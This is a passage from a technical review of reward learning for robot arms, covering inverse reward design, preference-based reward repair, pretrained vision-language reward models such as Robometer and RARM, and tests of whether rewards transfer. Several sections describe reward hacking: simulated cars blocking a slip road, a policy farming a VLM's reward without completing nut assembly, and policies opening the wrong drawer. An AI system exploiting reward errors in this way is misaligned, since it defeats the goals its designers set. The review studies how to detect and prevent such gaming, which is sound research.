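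SRI's main drawback is that it needs those labels. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states each, its score for pick and place with circling fell to 0.02. Even with far more data, policies sometimes exploited errors in the reward in states that the labels did not cover. A related method that predicts the right actions instead of the reward scored 0.70 with the same small dataset. Schwarzer and colleagues expect the learned reward to work better under changed dynamics, but they did not test this. SRI also requires new users to make the same kinds of errors as the people in its training data.

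### Transfer or data efficiency?

Much of this evidence concerns how quickly a method learns a reward, or how well a policy does in the original setting.

| Experiment | What changed after learning | How the researchers judged the reward |
|---|---|---|
| DemPref in simulation | Nothing | Similarity to the true weights |
| DemPref user study | Positions of objects | Participants' ratings of newly trained policies |
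| Demonstrations and comparisons in gridworlds | The map | Regret |
| T-REX and D-REX | Nothing | True performance of a newly trained policy |
| SRI on reach and pick-and-place tasks | Position of the goal | Distance to the goal |

None of these experiments changed the friction, the weight of an object or the robot's body. The DemPref study has the most realistic test of transfer, with real users and a real arm, but it compared five demonstrations with one demonstration plus 15 preference answers. It had no group that gave only preferences, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from combining the two sources.

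## Treating a hand-written reward as evidence

Engineers often skip demonstrations and comparisons and write the reward by hand. They choose a formula, watch what the arm does on a few test tables, and adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right. The formula then works on those tables, but it may be wrong for anything the tables didn't include.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed treating a hand-written reward as evidence about what its designer wants. Like a demonstration, the reward is informative only about the environments the designer had in mind. Inverse reward design (IRD) is the problem of inferring the true reward from this proxy. Most of the evidence on IRD comes from gridworlds and simulated designers, but in one study people wrote rewards for a simulated robot arm.

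### From a formula to a distribution over rewards

As in maximum-entropy IRL, the reward of a run is w · φ, where φ lists the run's features and w lists their weights. The designer has true weights w in mind but writes down proxy weights w̃. IRD assumes that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in training:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average feature vector of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment, so w · φ̃ is the expected true reward of that behaviour. A higher β means a more reliable designer. The proxy's weights matter only through the behaviour they produce, so two proxies that make the arm do the same thing in training are equally good evidence.

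Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w),

where the normaliser Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ̃′) over every proxy that the designer could have written, with φ̃′ the features that each one produces.

Suppose only two proxies are possible. One sends the block on a careful route around the wall, which loses 1 for extra time, and the other sends it on a shorter route that bumps the wall once. The designer writes the careful one. If the true penalty for a bump is 3, the routes are worth −1 and −3, and with β = 1 the designer would write the careful proxy 88% of the time. If there is no penalty, the routes are worth −1 and 0, and the designer would write it 27% of the time. If both candidate true rewards were equally likely beforehand, the one that penalizes bumps now has a probability of 77%. With β = 5 it would be 99%.

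Z has only two terms in this example. In practice, there are infinitely many possible proxies, and working out each term means solving a planning problem to find out how the robot would behave. Z also differs from one candidate to the next, so the algorithm can't ignore it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations:

- *Sampling*: draw a limited number of proxies, plan with each, and sum over those. Including the candidate w itself among them improved the results.
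- *Imaginary demonstrations*: replace Z with the normaliser from maximum-entropy IRL, which sums over runs instead of proxies, raised to the power β.

In the approximation with imaginary demonstrations, the robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, then runs ordinary IRL as if an expert had given it β demonstrations with the resulting features. A larger β represents more trust in the designer. Under this approximation, a proxy provides no more information than demonstrations in the same environment would, so it cannot resolve any ambiguity that IRL leaves when all demonstrations come from a single environment.

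### A glass that training never contained

Suppose one feature is touching a fragile object, but none of the training tables had such an object and the designer left the feature's weight at 0. No proxy could have made the arm touch a fragile object on those tables, so this feature is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z. Candidate weights of −10, 0 and +1 therefore give the proxy the same likelihood, and if they were equally likely before the proxy was observed, they are still equally likely afterward.

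On a new table, a glass stands on the direct route to the mark, and a detour costs 2.

| Weight on touching the glass | Value of direct route | Value of detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −10 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Worst case | −10 | −2 |
| Average | −3 | −2 |

A planner that uses the proxy's zero weight goes through the glass, while one that scores each route by its worst case takes the detour, and would take any detour that reduced the reward by less than 10. A planner that maximises the average reward also takes the detour here, but only narrowly. It would go through the glass if the detour reduced the reward by 4. If the candidate weights were −10, 0 and +10, their average would be zero, and this planner would act as if the designer had intended a zero weight. Because planning for the average ignores uncertainty about the reward, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case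 planning instead.

In their version, the robot samples several sets of reward weights from the posterior and looks for the run with the highest worst-case score across those samples. It can take the worst case over the whole run or separately at each step. The per-step version is more cautious and was much more robust in preliminary tests. Their explanation is that no single sampled reward has to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once.

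### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Adding the same number to the value of both routes doesn't change which is better, but it can change which has the better worst case if the number differs between candidates. Suppose an engineer replaces the feature "touches the glass" with "leaves the glass alone" and reverses the sign of its weight. The direct route is now worth 0 under every candidate, and the detour is worth 8, −2 or −3. Under each candidate, the better route and its margin are the same as before. But the worst case for the detour is now −3, so the cautious planner goes through the glass.

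The designer therefore has to choose what counts as zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three choices. If the initial state is zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average features of the training behaviour are zero, the robot falls back on its training behaviour. The third choice compares each run with all the others available under the same candidate. Using the training behaviour worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps. In the glass example, this choice gives the values in the table, because the arm never touched a glass in training.

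Worst-case planning also avoids new things that would be useful. Suppose someone fits a guide rail that helps the block slide onto the mark. If training contained no rails, the proxy provides no evidence about them, and the arm detours around the rail. More caution can't solve this, because the robot needs information about the new object. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it will have to ask the designer.

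### Lavaland

The researchers tested inverse reward design (IRD) in Lavaland, a gridworld where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test maps, 5% of the squares were lava, which the simulated designer had not anticipated. They counted the runs in which the robot entered lava.

In the side-effect version, lava had its own feature, but training gave no evidence about its weight, as with the glass. In the broken-correlation version, two sensors each classified squares as grass, dirt or target. They always agreed in training, but in the test maps the first classified lava as grass and the second classified it as target. A robot that took its proxy literally could head for the lava if the proxy relied on the second sensor. IRD gave equal probability to a reward that relied on the first sensor, so the cautious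 robot went to a square that both sensors classified as target. In both versions, the robot entered lava less often when it used IRD with worst-case planning than when it followed the proxy.

The harder version had no feature for lava. Each type of terrain produced its own distribution of 50 numerical measurements. The designer wanted +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot about lava. When the proxy was a linear function of the raw measurements, fitted to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains, IRD again kept the robot out of lava. Lava produced unfamiliar measurements, and some of the rewards that fitted the training behaviour gave those measurements a very low score. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

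These results show that IRD can detect aspects of the true reward that a proxy does not specify. They are weaker evidence that the robot remains useful, because a robot that never moved would also have avoided all the lava, and the test maps contained no beneficial new terrain.

A recent version of worst-case planning replaces the designer model with a correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward that has correlation ρ with the proxy on the states and actions that a trusted *reference policy* visits. They show that the best worst-case policy maximises

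ρm − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − m²),

where m is the policy's average proxy reward, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. Suppose ρ = 0.6. A policy with m = 2 and χ² = 5 scores 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so it is sure to beat the reference policy if the assumed correlation is right. A more aggressive policy with m = 3 and χ² = 25 scores 1.8 − 3.2 = −1.4, so it might do worse.

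In tests on five environments, this method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that also penalised departures from the reference policy. But the correlation doesn't limit the reward in states that the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. If there were a new glass on the table, the method could learn to handle it only if the reference policy had already handled it.

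### Asking the designer to compare imperfect proxies

A designer's finished proxy reward is evidence only about which behaviour is best in training. Suppose the training table has a fast quiet route, a slow quiet route and a fast noisy route. The fast quiet route will score highest under the proxy whether or not the designer cares about noise, so the proxy gives no information about how to trade noise against time on a table where that route is closed.

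*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gets this information by asking the designer to choose from a small set of proxies, none of which has to be good. If one proxy leads to the slow quiet route and another to the fast noisy one, the choice shows whether speed or quiet matters more. The algorithm picks the set with the highest expected information gain and uses IRD to update its posterior over reward functions after each answer. Z is easy to compute because it is now a sum over only the few proxies on offer. In another type of question, the designer sets the weights of one or a few features while the algorithm fixes the rest.

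Mindermann and colleagues tested active IRD with simulated designers on a flight-choosing task and a gridworld with 20 objects that the agent should approach or avoid. They measured regret in 100 new environments. After about five questions, even small sets of proxies chosen at random gave lower regret than ordinary IRD, and choosing the sets for their information gain reduced it further. Larger sets were more informative at first, but that result depends on people choosing as accurately from a long list as from a short one, which Mindermann and colleagues did not test with real users.

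Active IRD does not solve the problem of the glass, because the designer's choices provide no information about the weight on touching a glass unless there is one on a training table.

### Designing one reward per environment

Designers who already have varied training tables face a practical problem. Changing a weight to fix the arm's behaviour on one table often spoils it on another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment and combine them:

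P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃ₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w, environment 1) × … × P(w̃ₙ | w, environment n).

Each factor is the IRD likelihood for one environment. A proxy written for a room with a vase but no people is evidence about how far to stay from the vase, while one written for a room with a person is evidence about personal space. The proxies can have different weights because each has to produce good behaviour only in its own room. The robot then plans with the average of the resulting distribution, not its worst case.

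Ratner and colleagues tested this on a simulated seven-joint Jaco arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Sixty people recruited online used sliders to weight the distances from the arm's hand to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. Each person designed a single reward formula for all the environments and also a separate formula for each one. Designing them separately took less time, felt easier and led to lower regret. Across this study and a similar one in gridworlds, it took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. The advantage in regret remained when the researchers also applied IRD to the single formula, so it did not come only from treating the formula as evidence.

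Further gridworld studies showed when the method helps most. When the problem had five relevant features, the method was clearly better if each environment contained three or four of them. If each contained only two, the trade-offs were easy either way, and if each contained all five, each environment was as hard as the whole problem. The method saved significant time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Environments in which few rewards produced the right path took longer to tune but led to lower regret, because a proxy reward that works there rules out more alternatives.

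The arm study is the most direct evidence that IRD works for manipulators, but its task was easier than real reward design. Participants saw the path that the hidden true reward would produce and tried to reproduce it, so they never had to decide what the arm should do. The true reward was also a weighted sum of the same four features they controlled.

### What the inference requires

IRD can find the true reward only if that reward is among its candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if terrain is described by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to the true reward. Mindermann and colleagues tested such a mismatch. When the true reward depended on products of features but the algorithm assumed a weighted sum of features, it became confident but had high regret in new environments. It could learn these products when its candidates included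 them, even though the designer only saw weighted sums. Asking more questions can therefore make a robot more certain of a wrong reward, and worst-case planning offers little protection when every remaining candidate is wrong in the same way.

The model of designer error is just as important. The IRD likelihood treats errors as random and less likely the more they reduce the true reward in training. A designer may also consistently overlook something, such as how hard the arm grips. Ratner and colleagues treat proxies from different environments as independent given the true reward, so combining them makes this problem worse, as combining flawed demonstrations does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors and tests with human designers to later work.

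The main practical difficulty is planning, because evaluating a proxy means computing what the robot would do with it, and the algorithm has to evaluate many proxies. A gridworld planner takes a fraction of a second, and Ratner and colleagues could use a fast path planner because their arm only had to move through free space. For an arm that pushes or grasps objects, each evaluation could require a complete run of reinforcement learning. Active IRD limits the computation by planning in advance for a fixed pool of proxies (100 in one experiment), but even 100 training runs is a lot for a difficult manipulation task.

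### Repairing a proxy with preferences

Another approach is to accept that the proxy is wrong and correct it during training. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical argument for continuing to collect feedback. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, they prove that, under certain conditions, a reward fixed in advance must contain an enormous amount of information to be safe for a very capable agent. They suggest updating the reward through feedback and questions instead. Their proof assumes that the value of one outcome, or one group of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of others, which is probably too pessimistic for a task involving a block on a table.

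Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, introduced preference-based reward repair (PBRR). It keeps the designer's formula and adds a learned correction g:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is just the proxy.
2. Ask which is better, a run by this policy or a run by a reference policy.
3. Fit g to all the answers so far, and add it to the proxy.
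4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

The reference policy might come from a few demonstrations or simple rules. The comparisons are useful because the trained policy exploits the proxy's errors, and the reference policy usually doesn't.

The loss for g has three parts. The first is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second penalises any correction to runs in pairs that the proxy already ranked correctly, and the third penalises corrections to the preferred run in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. Suppose the proxy scores a run through the glass at 0 and the reference policy's detour at −2, but the person prefers the detour. The algorithm could add a bonus to the detour or subtract something for touching the glass. The third part penalises the bonus, so the loss favours subtracting. This should also help transfer, because a bonus for the detour would still attract the arm to that route on a table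 with no glass.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a gridworld where an agent waters tomatoes. None of these tasks involved a robot arm, and all the preferences came from the true reward with simulated noise. The proxies led to very bad behaviour. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy rewarded a high average speed, so the self-driving cars blocked the slip road to keep other vehicles from joining. In all four domains, PBRR matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward from preferences alone. It even worked with a randomly initialised reference policy. But it did not reach near-optimal performance in the gridworld when a random neural network replaced the designer's proxy, so it depends on the proxy containing some useful information.

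Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies from scratch on the repaired reward in the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, and these policies were close to optimal. Training for longer than during the repair maintained or improved performance in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance eventually fell in the insulin task. They recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. That may not be possible in a new environment, where the task can take more or less time to learn.

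The retraining used the original environments, so it tested whether the reward could be reused but not whether it would work under new dynamics. PBRR also compares complete runs, so its correction may include potential shaping that misleads the robot elsewhere. IRD can make an arm avoid the first glass it meets, but PBRR learns about glasses only after the arm has touched some during training, so simulation is the natural place to use it.

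### Corrected rewards for robot arms

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, corrected rewards for manipulation tasks in a similar way. They add a neural network's output to an existing reward and train the network on preferences. The existing reward can be a designer's formula, code written by a language model or a reward learned with AIRL. Unlike PBRR, their method uses the ordinary preference loss and no reference policy. In the tests by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, this method repaired the misleading proxies less efficiently than PBRR.

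On simulated Meta-World arms, learning a correction to a hand-written reward took fewer comparisons than PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward from preferences. When opening a lock and pressing a button, policies trained on the uncorrected rewards succeeded at most 60% of the time, while those trained on the corrected rewards reached 100%. The correction also worked when the hand-written formula had its sign reversed, because the network learned that lower scores from the formula meant better behaviour. In another test, continuing to train an AIRL reward on preferences stalled at 20% success, while keeping that reward fixed and adding a correction reached 100%.

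Cao and colleagues then trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real Franka arm. After 800,000 training steps, the policies trained with corrected rewards succeeded 95% of the time at both pushing a block and a task that involved picking one up. PEBBLE succeeded 90% of the time at pushing and 0% at the pick-up task. The preferences here came from the true reward. In a separate simulated test, five volunteers gave 400 answers about opening a window, and the corrected reward again led to faster learning than PEBBLE. But the volunteers could see each clip's total reward while judging it, so their answers may not have been fully independent of the true reward.

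These are good results for learning a manipulation task from an imperfect formula, but the experiments transferred a trained policy, not a reward, to the real arm. The researchers did not freeze a corrected reward and use it to train a new policy for a heavier block, an unfamiliar object or a different arm. Ratner and colleagues did test their combined rewards in new layouts, but only for a simulated arm moving through free space.

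## Using a pretrained reward model for robots

The methods so far all need evidence about the task itself or closely related ones. In 2025 and 2026, many researchers instead trained vision-language models (VLMs), neural networks that take images and text as input, on videos of many robots doing many tasks. Such a model scores any video against an instruction. To reuse it for a new task, an engineer changes the instruction, for example from "push the block to the mark" to "stack the red block on the blue one", and may not need new demonstrations.

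*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 reward models that build on pretrained networks. Depending on the model, the output may be the probability that the task is done, the fraction completed, or a judgment of which of two attempts is better. Most of the evidence below comes from real robot arms, and the rest from simulated ones.

### Training signals and their shortcuts

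| Training signal | What it teaches | Shortcut it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Time elapsed in a successful demonstration | The order of the task's stages | A score that rises with time, whatever the robot does |
| Ratings of how complete the final state is | Which requirements the result meets | Ignoring how the robot got there |
| Comparisons between attempts | Which attempt is better, without an exact score for either | Using the length of a video or the look of its dataset |
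| Clips played backwards | Progress can fall | Detecting reversed motion instead of lost progress |
| Real or simulated failures | What failure looks like | Recognising only the kinds of failure in the training data |

Labels based on time are popular because they need no manual annotation. If a demonstration has eight frames, frame 4 gets a progress label of 4/8 = 0.5. If the task is to move a block around a wall, this teaches the model to give a higher reward when the block is halfway around than when it is at the start. But the label also rises while the operator pauses or fumbles, so a model that only estimated elapsed time would fit the demonstrations almost perfectly.

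Researchers have tried to block this shortcut. GVL, which prompts an existing VLM without further training, shuffles the frames before asking for scores. ReWiND gives its network the position of the first frame only. But when Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 models on real-robot videos, scores within a run still followed how much of the run had elapsed more closely than the state of the task.

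Reversed clips are an easy substitute for failures, but an arm that drops a block doesn't move as it would in a reversed clip of a successful push. Simulators can produce more realistic mistakes. *DenseReward* (2026) describes a model that learns from simulated failures and recoveries. When the failures were left out of training, the model's average error in predicting progress rose from 0.081 to 0.131.

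### Robometer

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, combine several of these signals. Their model, Robometer, builds on an open VLM with four billion parameters. During training, it receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that length gives no clue to quality. It has three outputs:

- *progress*, a number from 0 to 1 for each frame of the first video;
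- *success*, the probability at each of those frames that the task is complete;
- *preference*, the probability that the first video shows the better attempt.

The model predicts progress and success at each frame from only that frame and earlier ones, so it can use a single video to score an attempt that is still under way.

Failed attempts are hard to label with progress. If the arm carries a block halfway and drops it, elapsed time is clearly the wrong measure, and scoring every frame by hand would be expensive. Robometer therefore learns from unlabelled failures only through comparisons. The training pairs come in three kinds:

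- *Different quality*: a success and a failure at the same task. The success wins.
- *Different tasks*: two videos of different tasks, with the instruction for one of them. The matching video wins, and the other has a progress target of 0. Half of these pairs come from a single dataset, so that the scenery doesn't give away the answer.
- *Rewound video*: part of a successful demonstration, and a version in which some of it plays backwards. The forward version wins, and the progress targets fall during the reversal.

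The training dataset, RBM-1M, contains about 1.06 million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. About 13% come from datasets that Liang and colleagues classify as mixing successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated.

They tested whether the preference output helps by training versions of the model without it. The table shows results on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and on real scenes absent from the training data. "Ranking" is the share of pairs of attempts that the model orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, so a perfect score is 1.

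| Training signals | Correlation with time, LIBERO | Ranking, LIBERO | Ranking, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress and preferences, no failures | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Progress and preferences, with failures | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

The version trained on progress alone followed time almost perfectly in successful videos but was the worst at ranking attempts. Training on preferences helped even without videos of failures, because rewound and different-task pairs need only successful videos. The 0.92 on LIBERO may be inflated, since both the training and the test failures came from adding random noise to successful runs. Rewound videos mattered most of the three kinds of pair, and removing them lowered the ranking score on real scenes from 0.64 to 0.48.

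Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, Robometer processes both videos together, and the comparison affects the progress score only through the layers the outputs share. This design improved ranking, but as a result, Skalse and colleagues' findings on what comparisons can determine do not apply to the progress score.

In a small test, Liang and colleagues also retrained versions of the reward on some LIBERO tasks. They then used them to train policies from scratch on two tasks outside the reward's training data, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Policies learned fastest with the full version, needing between a quarter and a half as much practice as with a reward for success alone.

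### RoboReward

In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) train a model to rate each completed attempt from 1 to 5. A 1 means no relevant change, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. They chose these ratings after an experiment with simulated robot arms, in which policies learned faster from predicted progress than from predicted success, and five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale.

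Most of their videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of successful demonstrations. A model that always answered 5 would fit those perfectly, so Lee and colleagues turned successes into graded failures in two ways:

- *Changing the instruction*: one video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove. With the instruction to put the pepper on the shelf, the same video is a partial success, because the robot at least moved the pepper. With the instruction to clean the pot, it is a complete failure. Language models write the new instructions, and a VLM checks that each rating fits.
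- *Cutting the video short*: the instruction stays the same, but the video ends before the robot finishes.

The training set also included real attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies and score the results. It contained 45,072 rated examples in total.

Without the manufactured failures, the smaller version's average error on the 1-to-5 scale rose from 0.85 to 1.45 on the benchmark. Its error on the RoboArena videos stayed at about 0.80, so real failures from one type of robot were not enough to teach the model about other types. Part of the improvement from manufactured failures may reflect the benchmark itself, because its other failures were made with the same two techniques. Nothing goes wrong in the videos these techniques produce, which show a competent robot either doing a different job or stopping early.

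### Turning a score into a reward

The simplest way to use a progress score p is to give it to the robot as the reward at every step, but this can reward delay. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the run ends when the block reaches the mark. Holding the block just short of the mark indefinitely, where p = 0.8, gives a return of 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, while finishing immediately gives 1. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the published recipe for Robometer, which also subtracts a penalty at each step. If the penalty is large enough, it removes the incentive to wait.

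Another option, which FLORA uses, is to reward success and add potential-based shaping with p as the potential. Errors in p then matter less, but the success signal has to be correct, and many systems also get that signal from a learned model.

With Robometer as the success detector, an attempt ends when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a job with several stages, the robot then moves on to the next instruction, and people only have to reset the scene. False positives are harmful here because they reward a mistake and end the attempt before the robot can correct it. In *VLAW* (2026), a VLM that answered yes or no predicted success too often. Counting an attempt as successful only when the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives in a sample of 40 attempts.

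Filtering data is less demanding because the model only has to rank recordings. Liang and colleagues used Robometer to pick 100 clips for each instruction from unlabelled recordings of a two-armed robot. On two tasks, policies fine-tuned on these clips succeeded 4.5 times as often, on average, as policies fine-tuned on clips chosen by the best alternative method.

### Withholding reward when confidence is low

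Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, reduce false positives by paying only for progress that their model can locate with confidence. RARM is a smaller vision model that takes no instruction. It learns from ordinary videos to recognise when two five-frame clips show the same part of a motion, and needs one successful demonstration of each new task:

1. Divide the demonstration into overlapping clips and give each a progress value according to its position in time.
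2. Compare the robot's latest five frames with all these clips and find the best match.
3. Check whether the match score exceeds that clip's threshold, which comes from comparing the demonstration with itself.
4. If it does, and the progress value is higher than any reached before, pay a reward of 1. Otherwise pay nothing and keep the old progress value.

Suppose the arm reaches a progress of 0.4 and then drops the block. The new frames may look most like the clip at 0.6, but if the match is weak, the arm gets no reward.

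Yang and colleagues illustrated the effect with one successful and one failed attempt at folding clothes. The failed attempt received half as much reward as the successful one with the confidence check, and 1.89 times as much without it. With Robometer's progress scores and the same rule of giving a reward of 1 for each new maximum, the failed attempt received 0.88 times as much as the successful one.

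One weakness of the rule is that the robot receives no direct penalty for dropping the block, because recorded progress never falls. Every advance also earns a reward of 1 regardless of its size, so ten small advances earn more than one large one before discounting. Yang and colleagues also expect difficulty with repetitive tasks, where similar images recur at different stages.

### Results on real arms

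In the experiments below, robots started with a pretrained policy and improved it using DSRL. This reinforcement learning algorithm keeps the policy's weights fixed and learns which noise to feed into the policy. The table gives success rates over 20 trials for the first four tasks and 30 for the others.

| Task | Before training | Reward for success only | RoboReward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
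| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 75% | 50% | – | – |
| Pull out a drawer | 10% | 90% | 80% | – | – |
| Move a bowl from a rack to the table | 20% | – | 55% | 85% | – |
| Put corn in a pot, then put on the lid | 20% | – | 20% | 70% | – |
| Open a drawer | 33% | 77% | – | 67% | 97% |
| Take an eraser out of a box | 17% | 67% | – | 67% | 83% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 7% | 47% | – | 17% | 77% |
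| Fold clothes with two arms | 7% | 23% | – | 30% | 83% |

The first two rows come from Lee and colleagues, who had a person judge success. They also tried Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots, which reached only 10% and 45%. The next two rows come from the Robometer study, which used the smaller version of RoboReward. The last four come from Yang and colleagues.

These experiments did transfer a reward, since the researchers applied a fixed reward model to new tasks or scenes and measured actual success. But each team's model did best in its own tests, and Robometer's results varied widely. In passing an object between two arms, Robometer did much worse than a success-only reward, so an inaccurate dense reward can be worse than a sparse one. RARM also used a demonstration of each task, which Robometer did not need. None of the tests changed friction or weight in a controlled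 way.

### Rewarding poor execution and the wrong object

*Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compares three reward models, ReWiND, GVL and Robo-Dopamine (a VLM fine-tuned to predict progress), with human judgements of real-robot videos from RoboArena. On simple picking and placing, the models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better 72–77% of the time. On tasks with tools, agreement fell to 52–62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

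The models gave too much reward to attempts that looked like progress. In one video, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In another, a robot poured nuts towards a plate and spilled some, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of bad behaviour in the training data. To test this, they added examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding examples of how the reward should change during a failure improved it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. They used human preferences to choose those reward examples, so the 10% improvement came from extra human feedback as well as the added failures.

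One objection is that the models lack information about force and touch, but this can't fully explain why they approve failures, because people recognised the failures without it. Another is that improving uncertainty estimates would take less effort than collecting failures. Tian and colleagues reply that successes alone give little basis for estimating how often a model will approve a failure. RARM is a partial counterexample because it sets its confidence thresholds from a single success, but there is limited direct evidence that its check works.

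Training a policy on a flawed reward can make the problem worse. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a nut-assembly policy collected more and more reward from a VLM without ever completing the task. Luo and colleagues found a subtler failure when they trained a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers. The starting policy succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the upper drawer instead 14.1% of the time.

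| Reward used for training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger version | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer on edited images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

An engineer who looked only at the success rate would think Robometer was working. The same thing happened when Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a real Franka arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on completion.

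When a penalty keeps a policy close to its starting point, reinforcement learning multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed, 14% open the wrong drawer and 69% do neither, with rewards of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the shares become about 35%, 29% and 35%. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both roughly double because both score far above the common failures they replace. Both would still become more common if successes scored slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures.

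The edited images in the last row of the table suggest a remedy. Before scoring an attempt, Luo and colleagues re-rendered it with every object not named in the instruction returned to its original position. The arm then received no reward for opening the wrong drawer. But the same edit would also put a toppled glass upright, so this reward could not penalise the arm for knocking it over.

### Compared with IRL and preference learning

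The main advantage of pretrained reward models is that they can be used for many goals and robots. Robometer and RoboReward take the goal as text, whereas a reward from AIRL usually needs new demonstrations when the goal changes, and one learned from preferences may need new comparisons. Pretrained models can also work with an arm that wasn't in their training data. Robometer's training data contained no SO-101 arms, but when Liang and colleagues trained policies for one from recorded attempts at two tasks, using Robometer's rewards gave, on average, 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative.

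The main drawback of pretrained reward models compared with IRL is that they have no theorems stating when a learned reward will lead to the right policy under new dynamics. This is partly because their time-based labels measure how far a skilled operator had got, so a progress score resembles a value function more than a reward. Unlike AIRL, a pretrained model doesn't separate the reward from the value function, so its score may still favour a block near the left end of the wall when the route on that side is closed.

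It is also harder to know what a pretrained model's score depends on. An engineer can read the penalty for a bump from a weighted sum of features, but not from four billion parameters. The score can even depend on how the instruction is worded. In a coffee-making video, Robometer's progress score stalled or fell when the instruction was brief but rose steadily when it described the steps in detail. The instruction is therefore a kind of proxy reward. If it doesn't mention the glass, the model will penalise the robot for breaking it only if the model happened to learn that penalty from its training videos, and Liang and colleagues did not train Robometer to recognise dangerous states.

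## Measuring whether a reward has transferred

Even where theorems about transfer exist, they rest on assumptions that people and robot arms only roughly satisfy, so anyone using a learned reward on a new tabletop has to test it. The table lists the main tests, from least to most demanding.

| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Labelled pairs of attempts | Errors in states that only a trained policy reaches |
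| Correlation with the true reward | Recorded transitions and the true reward | The same errors; it also penalises harmless shaping |
| Distance between reward functions | The same, and sometimes a model of the dynamics | Errors outside the chosen transitions |
| Scores for a starting policy's mistakes | One labelled batch of attempts | Mistakes that the policy doesn't make yet |
| Retraining | Complete runs of reinforcement learning | Errors that matter only in other targets |

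Most of the evidence comes from mazes, small random problems, a simulated running robot and a simulated two-joint arm that reaches for a point. One study used a real arm.

### Accuracy and correlation

The easiest test is to set aside some comparisons and count how many the reward predicts correctly. Tien and colleagues found that a reward can score well on this test and still train a policy that fails.

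One reason is that the held-out clips come from the same behaviour as the training clips. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that good results on a test set guarantee accuracy only for that kind of data, and optimising the reward changes the data. Optimisation pushes the policy towards states where the learned reward is high, and the reward is wrong in some of those states. Ellis and colleagues recommend drawing the test comparisons from the setting where the reward will be used. If people judged simulated clips but the reward is for a real arm, the test clips should show the real arm. This helps, but nobody knows which clips the new policy will produce until it has been trained.

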